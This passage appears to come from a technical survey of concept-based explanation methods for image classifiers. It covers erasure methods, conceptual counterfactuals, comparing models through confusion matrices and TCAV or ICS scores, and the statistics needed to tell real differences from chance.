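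### When the erasure method changes the answer

The erasure methods often give different explanations. The table shows the most common explanations for frog images that CLIP labelled correctly, with the share of images each one applies to. "Low" marks a concept with negative strength.

| Erasure method | Abductive explanation | Contrastive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ortho | Reptile (94%) | Reptile, insect, snail, low pigeon, low beef, low wheat (10%) |
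| Sparse decomposition | Reptile, marsh, snail, cricket, aquarium (2%) | Reptile (99%) |
| LEACE | None found | Insect, low monarch (78%) |

With Ortho, keeping only "reptile" is usually enough to preserve the label, but erasing only "reptile" rarely changes it. With sparse decomposition, erasing "reptile" almost always changes the label, but keeping only "reptile" is rarely enough to preserve it. The classifier is CLIP itself, so the maps between models can't explain this difference.

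The methods probably differ because Ortho keeps everything in the image's vector that lies outside the 150 concept directions, while sparse decomposition discards this remainder and rebuilds the vector from a few concepts. The remainder may contain plenty of evidence for "frog", and without it, losing one of the few concepts matters more. For the VGG19 networks, rebuilding the vector often changed the prediction before the program had erased anything, so Canizales and colleagues dropped sparse decomposition there. They found that no erasure method was consistently best and left the question of which one to use to future work. So for now, a claim that a concept is necessary or sufficient should name the erasure method, and it is more convincing if several methods agree.

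### Activations that no image would produce

An abductive test may keep one concept and erase 299, which could give the model activations unlike those of any real image. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this can happen with a simple example. Suppose all the activations for a class lie inside a circle. Combining the first coordinate of one point with the second coordinate of another can produce a point outside the circle, up to 1.41 times the radius from its centre. They also measured such shifts for three common ways of editing activations in language models.

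Grant and colleagues stress that a shift is harmless if it doesn't affect the later layers, but it can also activate parts of the network that real inputs never use. The test may then seem to confirm a mechanism that plays no role in normal operation. Contrastive explanations are probably safer in this respect because they usually erase far fewer concepts.

Canizales and colleagues acknowledge that erasure moves a vector slightly outside its usual range, so they fitted a separate return map from CLIP, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. They suspect that VGG19 had the least plausible explanations because of errors in the maps rather than how the network makes predictions.

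Another experiment removed concepts from the images themselves. An image generator replaced the parts of each picture that showed the concepts in a contrastive explanation, such as {sea, freight} for a ship or {driver, parking} for a car. 96% of the edited images kept their original label, though the labels should have changed if the explanations carried over to pictures.

Canizales and colleagues found that the activations of the edited images were still positive for the erased concepts, and concluded that the networks infer these concepts from context. For example, a ship on a white background may still activate "sea". Alternatively, the "sea" vector may partly represent ships. In either case, a contrastive explanation describes the effect of editing the activations and doesn't predict what the model would do with a photograph of a ship on dry land.

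### Concept changes that would correct a mistake

A contrastive explanation for a misclassified image shows how to change the wrong label, but the new label may be wrong too. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2021) presents CCE, a method that searches for changes that would produce the correct label. CCE can add concepts as well as remove them, and by any amount.

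CCE starts with a bank of ordinary CAVs, each trained on 100 images with the concept and 100 without. It scales each vector **c**ᵢ so that one unit equals the largest amount of the concept in the example images. It then finds weights wᵢ that minimise

loss(y, h(**a** + Σᵢ wᵢ**c**ᵢ)) + α‖**w**‖₁ + β‖**w**‖₂

where y is the correct label, **a** is the image's activation vector and h is the rest of the model. The first term falls as the model becomes more confident in the correct label, and the other two favour small changes to few concepts. If a zebra photograph labelled "dog" gets a large positive weight for "stripes", adding stripes would help to correct it.

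CCE limits the weights to keep the changes realistic. It can't add a concept that the image already has, remove one that it lacks, or add more than the largest amount in the examples. These limits apply to each concept separately, so the combination could still be unlike any real image. CCE returns one list of weights, which may not be the smallest correction or the only one.

Abid and colleagues tested CCE on 20 networks with planted faults. Each network learned to recognise five animals from 750 images, in which one animal always appeared with a particular object or setting. In one case, every training photograph of a dog showed snow. That network was 76% accurate on dogs with snow and 12% accurate on dogs without it. For each network, the researchers then collected 50 misclassified images that lacked the planted concept and checked whether CCE ranked that concept in its top three.

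| Method | Planted concept in the top three |
|---|---|
| CCE | 95% |
| CCE, one concept at a time | 91% |
| CoCoX, an earlier counterfactual method | 73% |
| CCE on a network without the fault | 4% |
| Random choice | 2% |
| Conceptual sensitivity | 0.3% |

The low result for the network without the fault shows that CCE wasn't simply suggesting snow for every dog without snow. Conceptual sensitivity did no better than chance, while adding a large amount of one concept at a time worked well. The two methods differ mainly in step size, so this is further evidence that a slope is of little use for explaining a single prediction.

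Searching for several concepts together improved the average only slightly, perhaps because each network had one planted fault. But for dogs that always appeared with chairs, it raised the success rate from 36% to 98%. A high rank doesn't show how much a fault lowers accuracy. CCE identified "building" in every misclassified elephant image, although that network's accuracy was only 10 points lower without buildings.

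Real shortcuts are usually less extreme than these, so Abid and colleagues also varied how often the concept appeared with the animal in training. CCE still found the concept in most test images when about 20% of that animal's training images contained it.

They also removed the planted concept from the bank. For dogs with beds, CCE then returned "sofa", "bedclothes" and "headboard", which would help a developer find the fault. For elephants with buildings, its top results were "horse", "cow", "pedestal", "car" and "bucket", from which few people would guess the fault.

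## Comparing models by their errors on images that contain a concept

A developer choosing between two models may want to know which makes fewer mistakes on photographs that show a face or a shadow. This is easier to find out than what a prediction depends on, because it requires only a set of images with the concept and each model's labels for them.

### Subtracting confusion matrices

A confusion matrix is a table with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. Each cell gives the share of the row's images that the model assigned to the column's class, and correct predictions lie on the diagonal. To compare two models, the user computes a matrix for each on the same images and subtracts one from the other. ConceptExtract, the interactive system by Zhao and colleagues, compares models this way on the photographs that contain the 50 image pieces its extractor scores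 highest for a concept.

Suppose 20 photographs of tench and 10 of barracouta, another fish, all show a human face. The two models might label them like this:

| True class and label | First model | Second model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tench labelled tench | 0.80 | 0.95 | +0.15 |
| Tench labelled barracouta | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Barracouta labelled barracouta | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
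| Barracouta labelled tench | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 |

The second model does better on tench and worse on barracouta, as we would expect if it uses a face as evidence for "tench". But a model that favours "tench" for any fish would give the same numbers, and we can't distinguish the two explanations from these matrices because every photograph contains a face. The matrices compare the models' performance when the concept is present, but they don't show whether either model uses it. A shortcut such as relying on the angler can even improve a model's results in this comparison.

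### Faces, stripes and sky in ImageNet

Zhao and colleagues tried the method on two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-101 and DenseNet. They chose ten classes that they describe as ResNet-101's worst: tench, barracouta, tabby, tiger cat, tiger, balloon, parachute, castle, church and vault. When ResNet-101 misclassified an image from these classes, it usually predicted another of the ten. They sampled 200 images per class and trained extractors for concepts including faces, stripes and sky.

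Faces had a high TCAV score for "tench". An earlier study found that a different network, InceptionV1, also relied on features related to people for this class. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest that the cause is the training data, not the architecture. Stripes had high TCAV scores for tabby, tiger cat and tiger, which ResNet-101 often confused with one another on images with stripes.

They subtracted the matrices and found that DenseNet did better than ResNet-101 on images with faces and worse on images with sky. This suggested that the two networks had complementary strengths, so they averaged the networks' class probabilities. The combined model was 81.8% accurate on the ten classes, compared with 80.0% for DenseNet and 80.5% for ResNet-101.

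### Whether a tench needs an angler

A high TCAV score doesn't show that the network would miss a tench in a photograph without a human face. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) tested an ImageNet classifier on photographs from Google Images. The classifier recognised 40 of 40 tench held by people, 39 of 40 in a net and 35 of 40 underwater. It rarely needed the person, so the earlier claim that it does badly on tench without people was too broad.

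Even the underwater result is uncertain. If the true error rate were the same for held and underwater fish, all five errors would fall in one of the two groups about 5% of the time. Fish are also harder to see in murky water, so the absence of a person may not have caused the errors.

There is also evidence that networks have learned to associate people with tench. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) altered images to make a classifier more confident in "tench", and human fingers or faces appeared in some of the results. The two findings are compatible because a network can use both the fish and the angler as evidence and still label the photograph correctly when only the fish is there.

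### Striped cats with the wrong label

Models may confuse the classes of striped cats more because of ImageNet's labels than because of the stripes. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, point out that the definitions of "tabby" and "tiger cat" overlap, and that many pictures labelled "tiger cat" show tigers. They ran a version of CLIP on the training images for these classes. It labelled 57% of the "tiger cat" images as tabbies, 24% as tigers and 7% as tiger cats.

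They take the 24% as an estimate of the share of these images that really show tigers. This is reasonable because the same model labelled 99% of the images in the "tiger" class as tigers and did not label any tabbies as tigers. A walk-through of another interactive system, *ConceptExplainer* (2022), includes 11 "tiger cat" images that a network had labelled "tiger", and all of them appeared to show tigers.

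When a network labels these pictures "tiger", it identifies the animal correctly, but its answer is counted as an error because the dataset's label is wrong. If one of two networks recognises more of the mislabelled tigers, subtracting the confusion matrices will make that network look worse on images with stripes. Before attributing a pattern of errors to a concept, someone should look at the images counted as errors.

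### Why the combined model did better

Averaging the outputs of two networks usually improves accuracy, even without any analysis of concepts. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) averaged two ResNet-50s trained from different random starting points. Each was about 76.2% accurate, and together they reached 77.3%, a gain of 1.1 points. Averaging a ResNet-50 with a DenseNet-121, which was only 75.6% accurate on its own, gave 77.7%, a gain of 1.5 points over the ResNet-50. The 1.3-point gain that Zhao and colleagues found lies between these two.

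One way to test their explanation would be to combine the models, giving DenseNet more weight on images with faces and ResNet-101 more weight on images with sky. If the concepts explain the gain, this should beat a plain average. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues ran a similar test with classes instead of concepts, using a ResNet-50 and a CLIP model. The ResNet was better at classes from nature and CLIP at human-made things, but weighting them accordingly raised accuracy only from 80.42% to 80.45%, which is fewer than 15 additional images classified correctly. When two networks differed only in architecture, their strengths didn't correspond to particular classes.

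Chance also affects the measured difference in accuracy. If one network's accuracy is near 80% on 2,000 images, its standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 2,000), or about 0.9 points. The difference between the two networks can be estimated more precisely because both labelled the same images, so only the images that one got right and the other got wrong affect it. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that 10.8% of images were of this kind for their ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. If the rate was similar here, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.108 / 2,000), or 0.7 points.

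The half-point gap between DenseNet and ResNet-101 could then easily be chance. The combined model's 1.3-point lead over ResNet-101 is more likely to be real. An average of two networks usually agrees with each of them more often than they agree with each other, which makes the standard error of that comparison smaller. So the combined model probably was better, but this is weak evidence that faces and sky contributed to the improvement.

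### Which images the comparison used

Zhao and colleagues don't say which part of ImageNet their 2,000 images came from. The validation set, which researchers normally use for testing, has only 50 images per class, so at least 150 of the 200 images per class came from elsewhere. They most likely came from the training set, because the labels of the official test set aren't public.

ResNet-101's 80.5% accuracy can't have come from just the 500 validation images for these classes, because 402 correct answers would be 80.4% and 403 would be 80.6%. On 2,000 images, 80.5% is exactly 1,610 correct answers. It is also surprisingly high for the network's ten worst classes, since its accuracy on ImageNet as a whole was only 77.4%. Testing it on its own training images would explain this, as would letting it choose among only ten labels. If the images did come from the training set, the comparison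 partly measures how well each network fitted images it was trained on.

The concept results rest on far fewer images. The top 50 pieces come from at most 50 photographs, or fewer if some supplied several pieces. If the photographs are spread evenly over the ten classes, each row of the matrix has five, so a single photograph changes a cell by 0.2. If the networks differ on 10.8% of the 50 photographs, only about five count towards the comparison. Even if DenseNet were right on all five, a split that one-sided, in favour of either network, would occur 6% of the time if both were equally likely to be right on each photograph.

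The photographs that contain a concept are unlikely to be spread evenly across the classes, though. Faces probably occur mostly with tench, and sky with balloons, parachutes, castles and churches. A model that does better on images with faces could therefore just be better at recognizing tench.

ResNet-101 also influenced which images entered the comparison, because the extractors take its activations as input. The top 50 pieces for "face" are the ones in which ResNet-101 encodes faces most clearly. If it encodes some faces poorly, the photographs with those faces will be missing, and those might be the photographs on which the two networks differ most. We can't tell which network this favours. The choice of classes probably biases the comparison against ResNet-101, because the classes on which a network did worst partly reflect chance.

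### Obstacles in the shade

The second case study concerned the segmentation model that labels each pixel of a road scene as road, obstacle or background. While exploring the image pieces, a user noticed that the model sometimes missed an obstacle in a tree's shadow. To see whether this was a coincidence, the user trained an extractor for "shadow". The confusion matrix showed more errors on images with shadows than on images with other concepts, such as standard obstacles. TCAV scores also suggested that shadow influenced all three labels.

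Zhao and colleagues then added artificial shadows to the training images. They drew a random line across the box around an obstacle, darkened one side and blurred the edge. They trained two models on these images and measured the overlap (IoU) between the predicted and true regions:

| Model and region | Without artificial shadows | With artificial shadows |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-FCN, obstacles | 50.6 | 53.1 |
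| DenseNet-FCN, road | 75.8 | 83.6 |
| DenseNet-FCN, background | 95.4 | 96.8 |
| DeepLabV3+, obstacles | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| DeepLabV3+, road | 82.8 | 82.8 |
| DeepLabV3+, background | 96.8 | 96.8 |

This is stronger evidence than the confusion matrix because it comes from a change to the training data. The obstacle results with shadows have standard deviations of 0.5 for DenseNet-FCN and 0.3 for DeepLabV3+. None are reported for the baselines, but if the baselines vary about as much, the gains are too large to be due to chance.

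However, it isn't clear that the shadows caused the gains. Zhao and colleagues describe the improved DenseNet-FCN as "fine-tuned", which suggests that it received additional training, and they don't say whether the baseline received the same amount. This is a real concern because DenseNet-FCN improved about three times as much on road as on obstacles, even though the artificial shadows fell on obstacles. The baseline may not have finished training, or the darkened boxes may also have contained some road, so that the model learned to recognise road in shadow. DeepLabV3+ showed no gain on road, and its smaller gain on obstacles is more convincing than DenseNet-FCN's, as long as its own baseline was trained equally.

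Altering training images can also help for reasons unrelated to the intended concept. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) trained object detectors on images with altered surroundings. All of these detectors did better than the one trained only on the original dataset, even on unaltered test images. A fair test for shadows would give every model the same amount of training and include a model trained on images with some other alteration, such as random bright patches. It would also report results separately for test images with and without shadows. If shadows were the problem, most of the gain should appear on images that contain them.

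Zhao and colleagues also interviewed one industry expert with more than 15 years of experience in computer vision. They demonstrated the system to him over a video call, and he thought it had great potential for collecting similar difficult cases, such as objects in shadow. One person's favourable first impression of a demonstration doesn't show that developers would reach correct conclusions with the system, and Zhao and colleagues say that it still needs a full evaluation in real applications.

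### A better comparison

A more reliable comparison would use test images that neither model trained on and concept labels that don't come from either model's activations. People could supply the labels, or a separate detector could, with people checking a sample. Both models would then classify every image.

The next step is to count b, the images that only the first model gets right, and c, the images that only the second gets right. If n is the number of images with the concept, the difference in accuracy and its standard error are:

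difference = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Suppose n is 400, b is 30 and c is 14. The first model is 4 points more accurate, with a standard error of 1.6 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 7 points. If we treated the models as if they had labelled different images, the standard error would be about 2.7 points for accuracies near 80%, and the interval would include zero.

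McNemar's exact test uses the same counts to check whether the 44 images could have split 30 to 14 by chance. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) uses this test to compare language models that answered the same medical exam questions. Testing many concepts also requires a stricter threshold, since a few will show a difference by chance.

Confidence intervals can change the conclusion of a comparison. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) reanalysed a well-known ranking of 52 networks by how closely their errors matched people's. Every network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. In the reanalysis, people still agreed with each other more than networks agreed with people.

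The last requirement is a set of matched images without the concept. If DenseNet leads by 6 points on tench with faces and by 6 points on tench without them, it is simply better at tench. The quantity of interest is how much the lead changes:

change in lead = (lead on images with the concept) − (lead on images without it)

The two sets should be alike in everything else, which is difficult to achieve with ordinary photographs. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* describes a network that was less confident about cups in pictures without dining tables. The network might have relied on the tables. Another possible reason is that the pictures without tables include sports stadiums, where cups are tiny, and shrinking the images to the network's input size may leave too few pixels to recognise them.

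These comparisons need more images than people tend to use. If two networks differ on 10.8% of images, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference at the usual 5% significance threshold requires about 340 images with the concept. Detecting a 5-point change in one network's lead over the other requires about twice as many images in each set. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images of tench, so a serious test of faces and tench would need new photographs.

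### Studies that come close

*ImageNet-X* (Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) provides a shared labelled test set. Trained annotators compared each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with three typical images of its class and marked which of 16 factors differed, such as pose, lighting, texture or an object blocking the view. For each factor, the error ratio is a model's error rate on images with that factor divided by its overall error rate. If one model has an error rate of 20% overall and 30% on blocked objects, and another has 10% and 15%, both have a ratio of 1.5. The second model is better, but blocked objects increase both models' error rates by the same proportion.

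Across 209 models, those with similar overall accuracy also had very similar accuracy on each factor, which is a reason to be sceptical when 50 images suggest that two similar ImageNet networks have opposite strengths. ImageNet's own labels were least reliable for the factors with the most errors, so some of the shared weaknesses may be labelling mistakes, as with the tiger cats. Training on different data may matter more than architecture. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) used these factor labels to compare models and found lower error ratios for CLIP models than for models with ordinary supervised training.

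*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate object detector to rank natural photographs of an object by how clearly they show a cue, then compares a model's accuracy on photographs with and without the cue, taken from the two ends of the ranking. People agreed with the detector in at least 90% of the cases they checked. In one comparison, Llama 3.2 recognised fire hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes but 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. Hosseini and colleagues warn that their results can't be used to compare models directly. One obstacle is that they report whichever cue produced the largest accuracy gap for each model and object, so two models' results may be about different cues.

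*A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (Li, 2026) comes closest to the full design. Li cut 800 objects of eight kinds, such as cars, cats and airplanes, out of photographs and pasted each one over eight kinds of background, including sky, sea and buildings. Li scaled all the objects to the same size, which avoids the problem with the tiny cups. Forty ImageNet classifiers labelled the 6,400 resulting images and the same objects on plain grey. In one half of the classifiers, average accuracy on airplanes was 51 points lower over buildings than on grey, but 4 points lower over clouds.

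Pasting can cause errors, so Li also pasted each object back into its own surroundings. Li used the other half of the classifiers for testing, excluding any whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 out of 800 after this pasting. The confidence intervals come from resampling the original photographs, because each photograph appears in eight images, which are therefore not independent.

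Li used the first half of the classifiers to find the hardest way of assigning a different background to each kind of object, then tested that assignment on the other half with new photographs. Average accuracy was 43.7% on the hardest assignment and 50.3% on random ones. In 79 pairs of classifiers, one was reliably better than the other over all the backgrounds on the new photographs. The order reversed in some pairs on the hardest assignment, but no reversal was clear enough to meet Li's criterion. The backgrounds that hurt one group of classifiers mostly hurt the others too. This makes it less likely that ResNet-101 and DenseNet really have opposite strengths with sky and faces, although smaller differences between models could still exist and pasted objects are less natural than photographs.

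## Comparing how much models rely on a concept

Two classifiers can make the same mistakes on photographs of tench with anglers even if only one of them uses the angler as evidence. A developer might compare the models' TCAV scores for "person" to find out which one does. But models that depend on the concept to very different degrees can have the same score, even though scores always lie between 0 and 1 and so seem comparable.

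### Why equal scores can hide different reliance

A TCAV score uses only the sign of a concept's effect on each image, so two models could both score 0.86 for "person" on tench photographs even if removing the person lowered the tench probability by 0.4 in one model and by 0.01 in the other.

Comparing the sizes of the sensitivities wouldn't solve the problem, because each model's activation space has its own scale. If we double all the activations at one layer of a network and halve the weights that the next layer applies to them, every output stays the same, so the network relies on each concept exactly as before. But a step of length one along the CAV now has half the effect, so every sensitivity falls by half. When two separately trained models have different sensitivities, some of the difference may be due to scale.

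It's also unclear which layers to compare. A network with 50 layers has no counterpart to the 80th layer of a deeper one, and even two layers of the same network can give different results. Nicolson et al. call CAVs from two layers consistent if adding one to the earlier layer's activations changes the later layer's activations in the same way as adding the other to them directly. They argue that CAVs from different layers generally can't meet this condition, so the "stripes" vectors at two layers represent different changes. *GCAV* (2025) reports that TCAV scores fluctuated between layers in three architectures. Its method for combining layers reduced the fluctuation, but the average scores still differed between architectures. We can't tell whether those differences reflect reliance, because we don't know how much each model actually relies on the concepts.

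Two models can get very different scores for a concept that neither uses. Each model's sensitivity to the concept will be a tiny number whose sign depends on which example images the user happened to pick, so one model can score 0 and the other 1. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that collecting more examples doesn't help much, because the sign can remain random even as the CAV becomes more stable.

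Schnoor and colleagues replace each yes-or-no count with Φ(αS), where S is the sensitivity, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α sets how sharply the function rises. With α = 1, a sensitivity of 0.01 counts as 0.504 and a sensitivity of 2 counts as 0.977. A concept that neither model uses should therefore score close to 0.5 in both. This removes many false differences, but it doesn't measure reliance. With one of the settings they recommend, the result is the probability that the sensitivity is truly positive. A score of 0.99 then means that we can be confident about the direction of the effect, but the effect may be very small.

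Tokas and colleagues checked how well TCAV scores agree with the effect of hiding a concept. They trained three architectures on photographs of faces and of everyday scenes. For each concept and class, they blacked out the concept in 100 images and averaged the drop in the class probability. The rank correlation between these drops and the TCAV scores was 0.19 to 0.32 for faces and 0.03 to 0.12 for scenes. We shouldn't expect perfect agreement, since blacking out a region also removes whatever else is there. But correlations this low mean that a TCAV score is a poor guide to how much the output would change without the concept.

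### What has to stay the same

A difference between two models is evidence of different reliance only if nothing else could easily have caused it. In practice, this means keeping several things fixed:

- **Images.** Both models need the same images, since a concept may matter more in some pictures than in others.
- **Concept.** The same examples or words should define the concept for both models. If the method uses CAVs, the user should also check that they separate new images about equally well.
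- **Change.** Both models should face an equivalent change. Subtracting a vector of the same length from each model's activations doesn't achieve this, because the scales differ.
- **Output.** The comparison should use the same class and the same quantity, normally the probability.

Training each architecture several times from different random starting points also helps. If two models with the same architecture differ as much as two models with different architectures, the difference can't be attributed to architecture.

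Changing the image is the simplest way to meet these conditions, because every model can receive the same pair of images. The masking method of Tokas and colleagues uses SigLIP, a vision-language model similar to CLIP, to choose the images and the regions to hide, so neither choice depends on the model under study. Once the masked images exist, testing another model takes 6 to 11 seconds, whereas TCAV must be rerun from the start.

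They used the method to compare ten image-captioning models. For each caption, they added up the probabilities of words such as "he", subtracted those of words such as "she", and measured how the difference changed when they hid each of 79 kinds of object. Ties were among the 20 objects that most pushed captions towards male words in nine of the ten models, and cakes were among the 20 that most pushed them towards female words in seven.

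These comparisons use ranks, as Tokas and colleagues recommend. Their final scores aren't suitable for comparing sizes because each score is the average change divided by its standard deviation. Suppose hiding a tie lowers one model's output by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.005, and lowers another's by 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The scores are 2 and 1, so the model with the much smaller change gets the higher score. The average change before this division is a better measure for comparing reliance.

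Masking also can't hide a concept that has no specific location in the image, such as lighting. Some models may be less affected by blank patches in general, perhaps because their training images contained similar patches. A useful check is to hide an equally large region without the concept and subtract that effect from the effect of hiding the concept.

### Pasting objects into scenes

To test whether a method can detect a difference in reliance, we need two models whose difference we already know. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, created such a pair. They cut out ten kinds of object, such as dogs, birds and backpacks, and pasted them at random positions into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each object was between a third and half the size of the scene image. They made 1,000 images for each of the 100 combinations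 of object and scene, and left out scene images that already contained any of the ten kinds of object.

Each image has two correct labels, one for the object and one for the scene. Yang and Kim trained one ResNet-50 on the object labels and another on the scene labels, then removed either the object or the scene from the test images:

| Test images | Accuracy of object model | Accuracy of scene model |
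|---|---|---|
| Object and scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

With ten classes, guessing would give 10% accuracy. The object model needs the objects and can do without the scenes, and the reverse is true of the scene model. Nicolson et al. object that it is hard to establish the true relationship between concepts and predictions when the images are real photographs. The removal checks answer this objection for whole objects, but not for their properties. For example, they don't show whether the object model recognises dogs by their fur, their outline or something else.

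The model contrast score (MCS) measures whether a method detects the difference:

MCS = G(model that needs the concept) − G(model that doesn't)

G is the importance that the method assigns to the concept, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a heat map, G is the average brightness inside the object's outline, averaged over correctly classified images. For TCAV, G is the TCAV score. If a method gives objects a score of 0.8 in the object model and 0.3 in the scene model, the MCS is 0.5. A method that rates everything as unimportant would do well if the test checked only the scene model, but its MCS is zero because the MCS is the difference between the two scores.

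TCAV had the highest MCS of the seven methods that Yang and Kim compared. Grad-CAM, a heat map based on the last convolutional layer, scored almost as high. The other five were heat maps based on gradients with respect to the pixels. The best of them was SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation, which tends to highlight edges, gave much the same map whether or not the model relied on the object.

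However, the ranking depends partly on the scale of each method. TCAV scores often reach 0 or 1, while the average brightness of a region rarely does. A method that gives a concept a score of 0.9 in one model and 0.3 in the other gets a higher MCS than a method that gives 0.3 and 0.1, although the first score is three times the second in both cases.

The way Yang and Kim combined layers may also have helped TCAV. They computed a score at each of several layers, discarded the scores that failed a significance test, and averaged the rest. The averages for the object model and the scene model could therefore come from different layers. Scores near 0.5, which are correct for an irrelevant concept, are also the most likely to fail the test.

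### A dog in one scene or in all of them

Few real models differ as completely as the object and scene models do. For a finer test, Yang and Kim trained ten more scene classifiers and varied how many of the ten scene classes contained a pasted dog. In the first classifier's training data, only bamboo forests had dogs, so a dog was enough to identify a bamboo forest. In the last one's data, every class had dogs, so a dog was no help. Bamboo forests always had dogs in training. The table shows how accurately each classifier recognised new pictures of bamboo forests:

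| Scene classes with dogs in training | With dog | Without dog | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 78% | 19 |
| 20% | 98% | 77% | 21 |
| 30% | 96% | 81% | 15 |
| 40% | 95% | 75% | 20 |
| 50% | 96% | 78% | 18 |
| 60% | 95% | 81% | 14 |
| 70% | 92% | 93% | −1 |
| 80% | 93% | 93% | 0 |
| 90% | 92% | 93% | −1 |
| 100% | 95% | 93% | 2 |

Yang and Kim computed an MCS for each classifier by subtracting the dog's importance in the 100% classifier from its importance in that classifier. TCAV's scores had the highest correlation with the drop in accuracy, closely followed by Grad-CAM's. The other methods' scores changed much less from one classifier to the next.

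This is a better comparison of methods than the first one because a correlation doesn't depend on scale. But the decline in the table is less gradual than intended. Accuracy drops by 14 to 21 points for the first six classifiers and hardly at all for the last four. A method that only separated these two groups would have a correlation of 0.97 with the drop, and one whose scores fell in equal steps would reach 0.87. The test can therefore identify methods that don't respond to reliance, but it can't show how precisely a method measures it.

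### ICS on the same images

Schrouff and colleagues used the same images to test ICS, which attributes part of a prediction to a concept by comparing the image with a baseline. They trained new object and scene models and computed the MCS for each layer. They repeated the calculation with resampled concept images to see how much the results depended on the CAVs.

They set a different target for TCAV. A concept should score 1 in a model that needs it and 0.5 in a model that doesn't, so the ideal MCS is 0.5. An MCS of 1, the highest possible value, would mean that the concept lowers the class scores in the model that doesn't need it. For ICS, an irrelevant concept should score close to zero, so a larger MCS is better.

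The table shows the median MCS in a ResNet-50 for one object and one scene, with 95% intervals in brackets. ICS uses the forgetting baseline, which subtracts a fixed amount (here λ = 100) of the concept direction.

| Concept and layer | TCAV | ICS |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, third block | 0.04 (−0.36 to 0.51) | 0.00 (−0.19 to 0.23) |
| Dog, fourth block | 0.37 (−0.02 to 0.91) | 0.07 (−0.07 to 0.21) |
| Dog, fifth block | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.48 (0.36 to 0.65) |
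| Dog, last layer | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.75 (0.70 to 0.79) |
| Bedroom, third block | 0.55 (0.32 to 0.69) | 0.10 (−0.08 to 0.29) |
| Bedroom, fourth block | 0.42 (0.17 to 0.75) | 0.44 (0.17 to 0.68) |
| Bedroom, fifth block | 0.85 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.72 (0.57 to 0.84) |
| Bedroom, last layer | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.90 (0.87 to 0.92) |

At the last layer, ICS clearly separates the models for both concepts, while TCAV's result for "dog" can be anything from 0 to 1 depending on the resampled images. This is consistent with the good result that Yang and Kim found for TCAV, because they averaged over layers, which can hide the instability of any single layer.

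Scenes are a harder test of ICS than objects. In the deeper layers, a linear classifier can identify objects well only in the object model, so checking whether the layer encodes "dog" would be enough to tell the two models apart. But both models encode scenes there, even though only the scene model needs them. The large difference in ICS for "bedroom" is therefore good evidence that ICS reflects how much a model uses a concept, not just whether the model encodes it.

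In the earlier blocks, ICS often fails to detect a known difference between the models. With a black image as the baseline, the MCS for "dog" is 0.00 in the fourth block, 0.06 in the fifth and 0.17 in the last layer. Someone who compared only the fourth block might conclude that the two models rely on dogs equally little. With ICS, it is safest to compare models at the last layer.

Wide layers are a particular problem. Schrouff and colleagues found on their coloured-bars dataset that the MCS fell from 45% to 15% when they reduced the number of concept images per activation from 30 to 0.1. If two models have layers of different widths and the user trains both CAVs on the same 100 images, the wider model may appear to rely less on the concept only because its CAV is worse. Adding flipped and recoloured copies of the concept images improved the ICS results in most layers.

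The forgetting baseline also may not make an equivalent change in each model. If one model's activations are twice as large as another's, subtracting 100 units from both removes half as large a share of the concept from the first. Black-image and occluding baselines adjust to the scale of the activations, so they are fairer for comparing models, although the black image gave much smaller differences here.

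### How ICON divides up a layer

TCAV and ICS examine one concept at a time, so either can mistakenly attribute to one concept the influence of another that often appears with it. ICON, the method Rane and colleagues used to track a planted shortcut through a skin-lesion classifier, analyses all the concepts together and estimates the share of the variation in a layer's activations that each one explains.

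The method needs a probe dataset, which is a set of images that the model didn't train on, with labels for every concept and for the correct class. **H** is a table of activations with one row per image and one column per activation. **C** is a table of labels with one row per image and one column for each concept, plus columns for the outcome, which is what the model is supposed to predict. The program first rescales every column to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then takes these steps:

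1. **Find a shared component.** Partial least squares looks for a weighted sum of activations and a weighted sum of labels that vary together as strongly as possible. It chooses weight vectors **u** and **v**, each of length one, to maximise Cov(**Hu**, **Cv**). If a lens artifact strongly affects the activations, for example, it gets a large weight in **v**.
2. **Subtract and repeat.** The program removes from each table the part that its own component accounts for, then looks for the next pair. It stops when a new pair would explain less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the tables.
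3. **Measure the component.** The component **h** = **Hu** has one value per image. Its explained share of the layer's variance is ‖**γ**‖² Var(**h**) R² / Var(**H**), where **γ** records how strongly each activation follows **h**, and R² is the share of **h** that a linear regression on the labels can explain.
4. **Divide it among the concepts.** The program ranks the concepts by the size of their weights in **v** and adds them to the regression one at a time. Each concept receives only the variance that the higher-ranked ones haven't already explained. Statisticians call this a sequential, or Type I, sum of squares.
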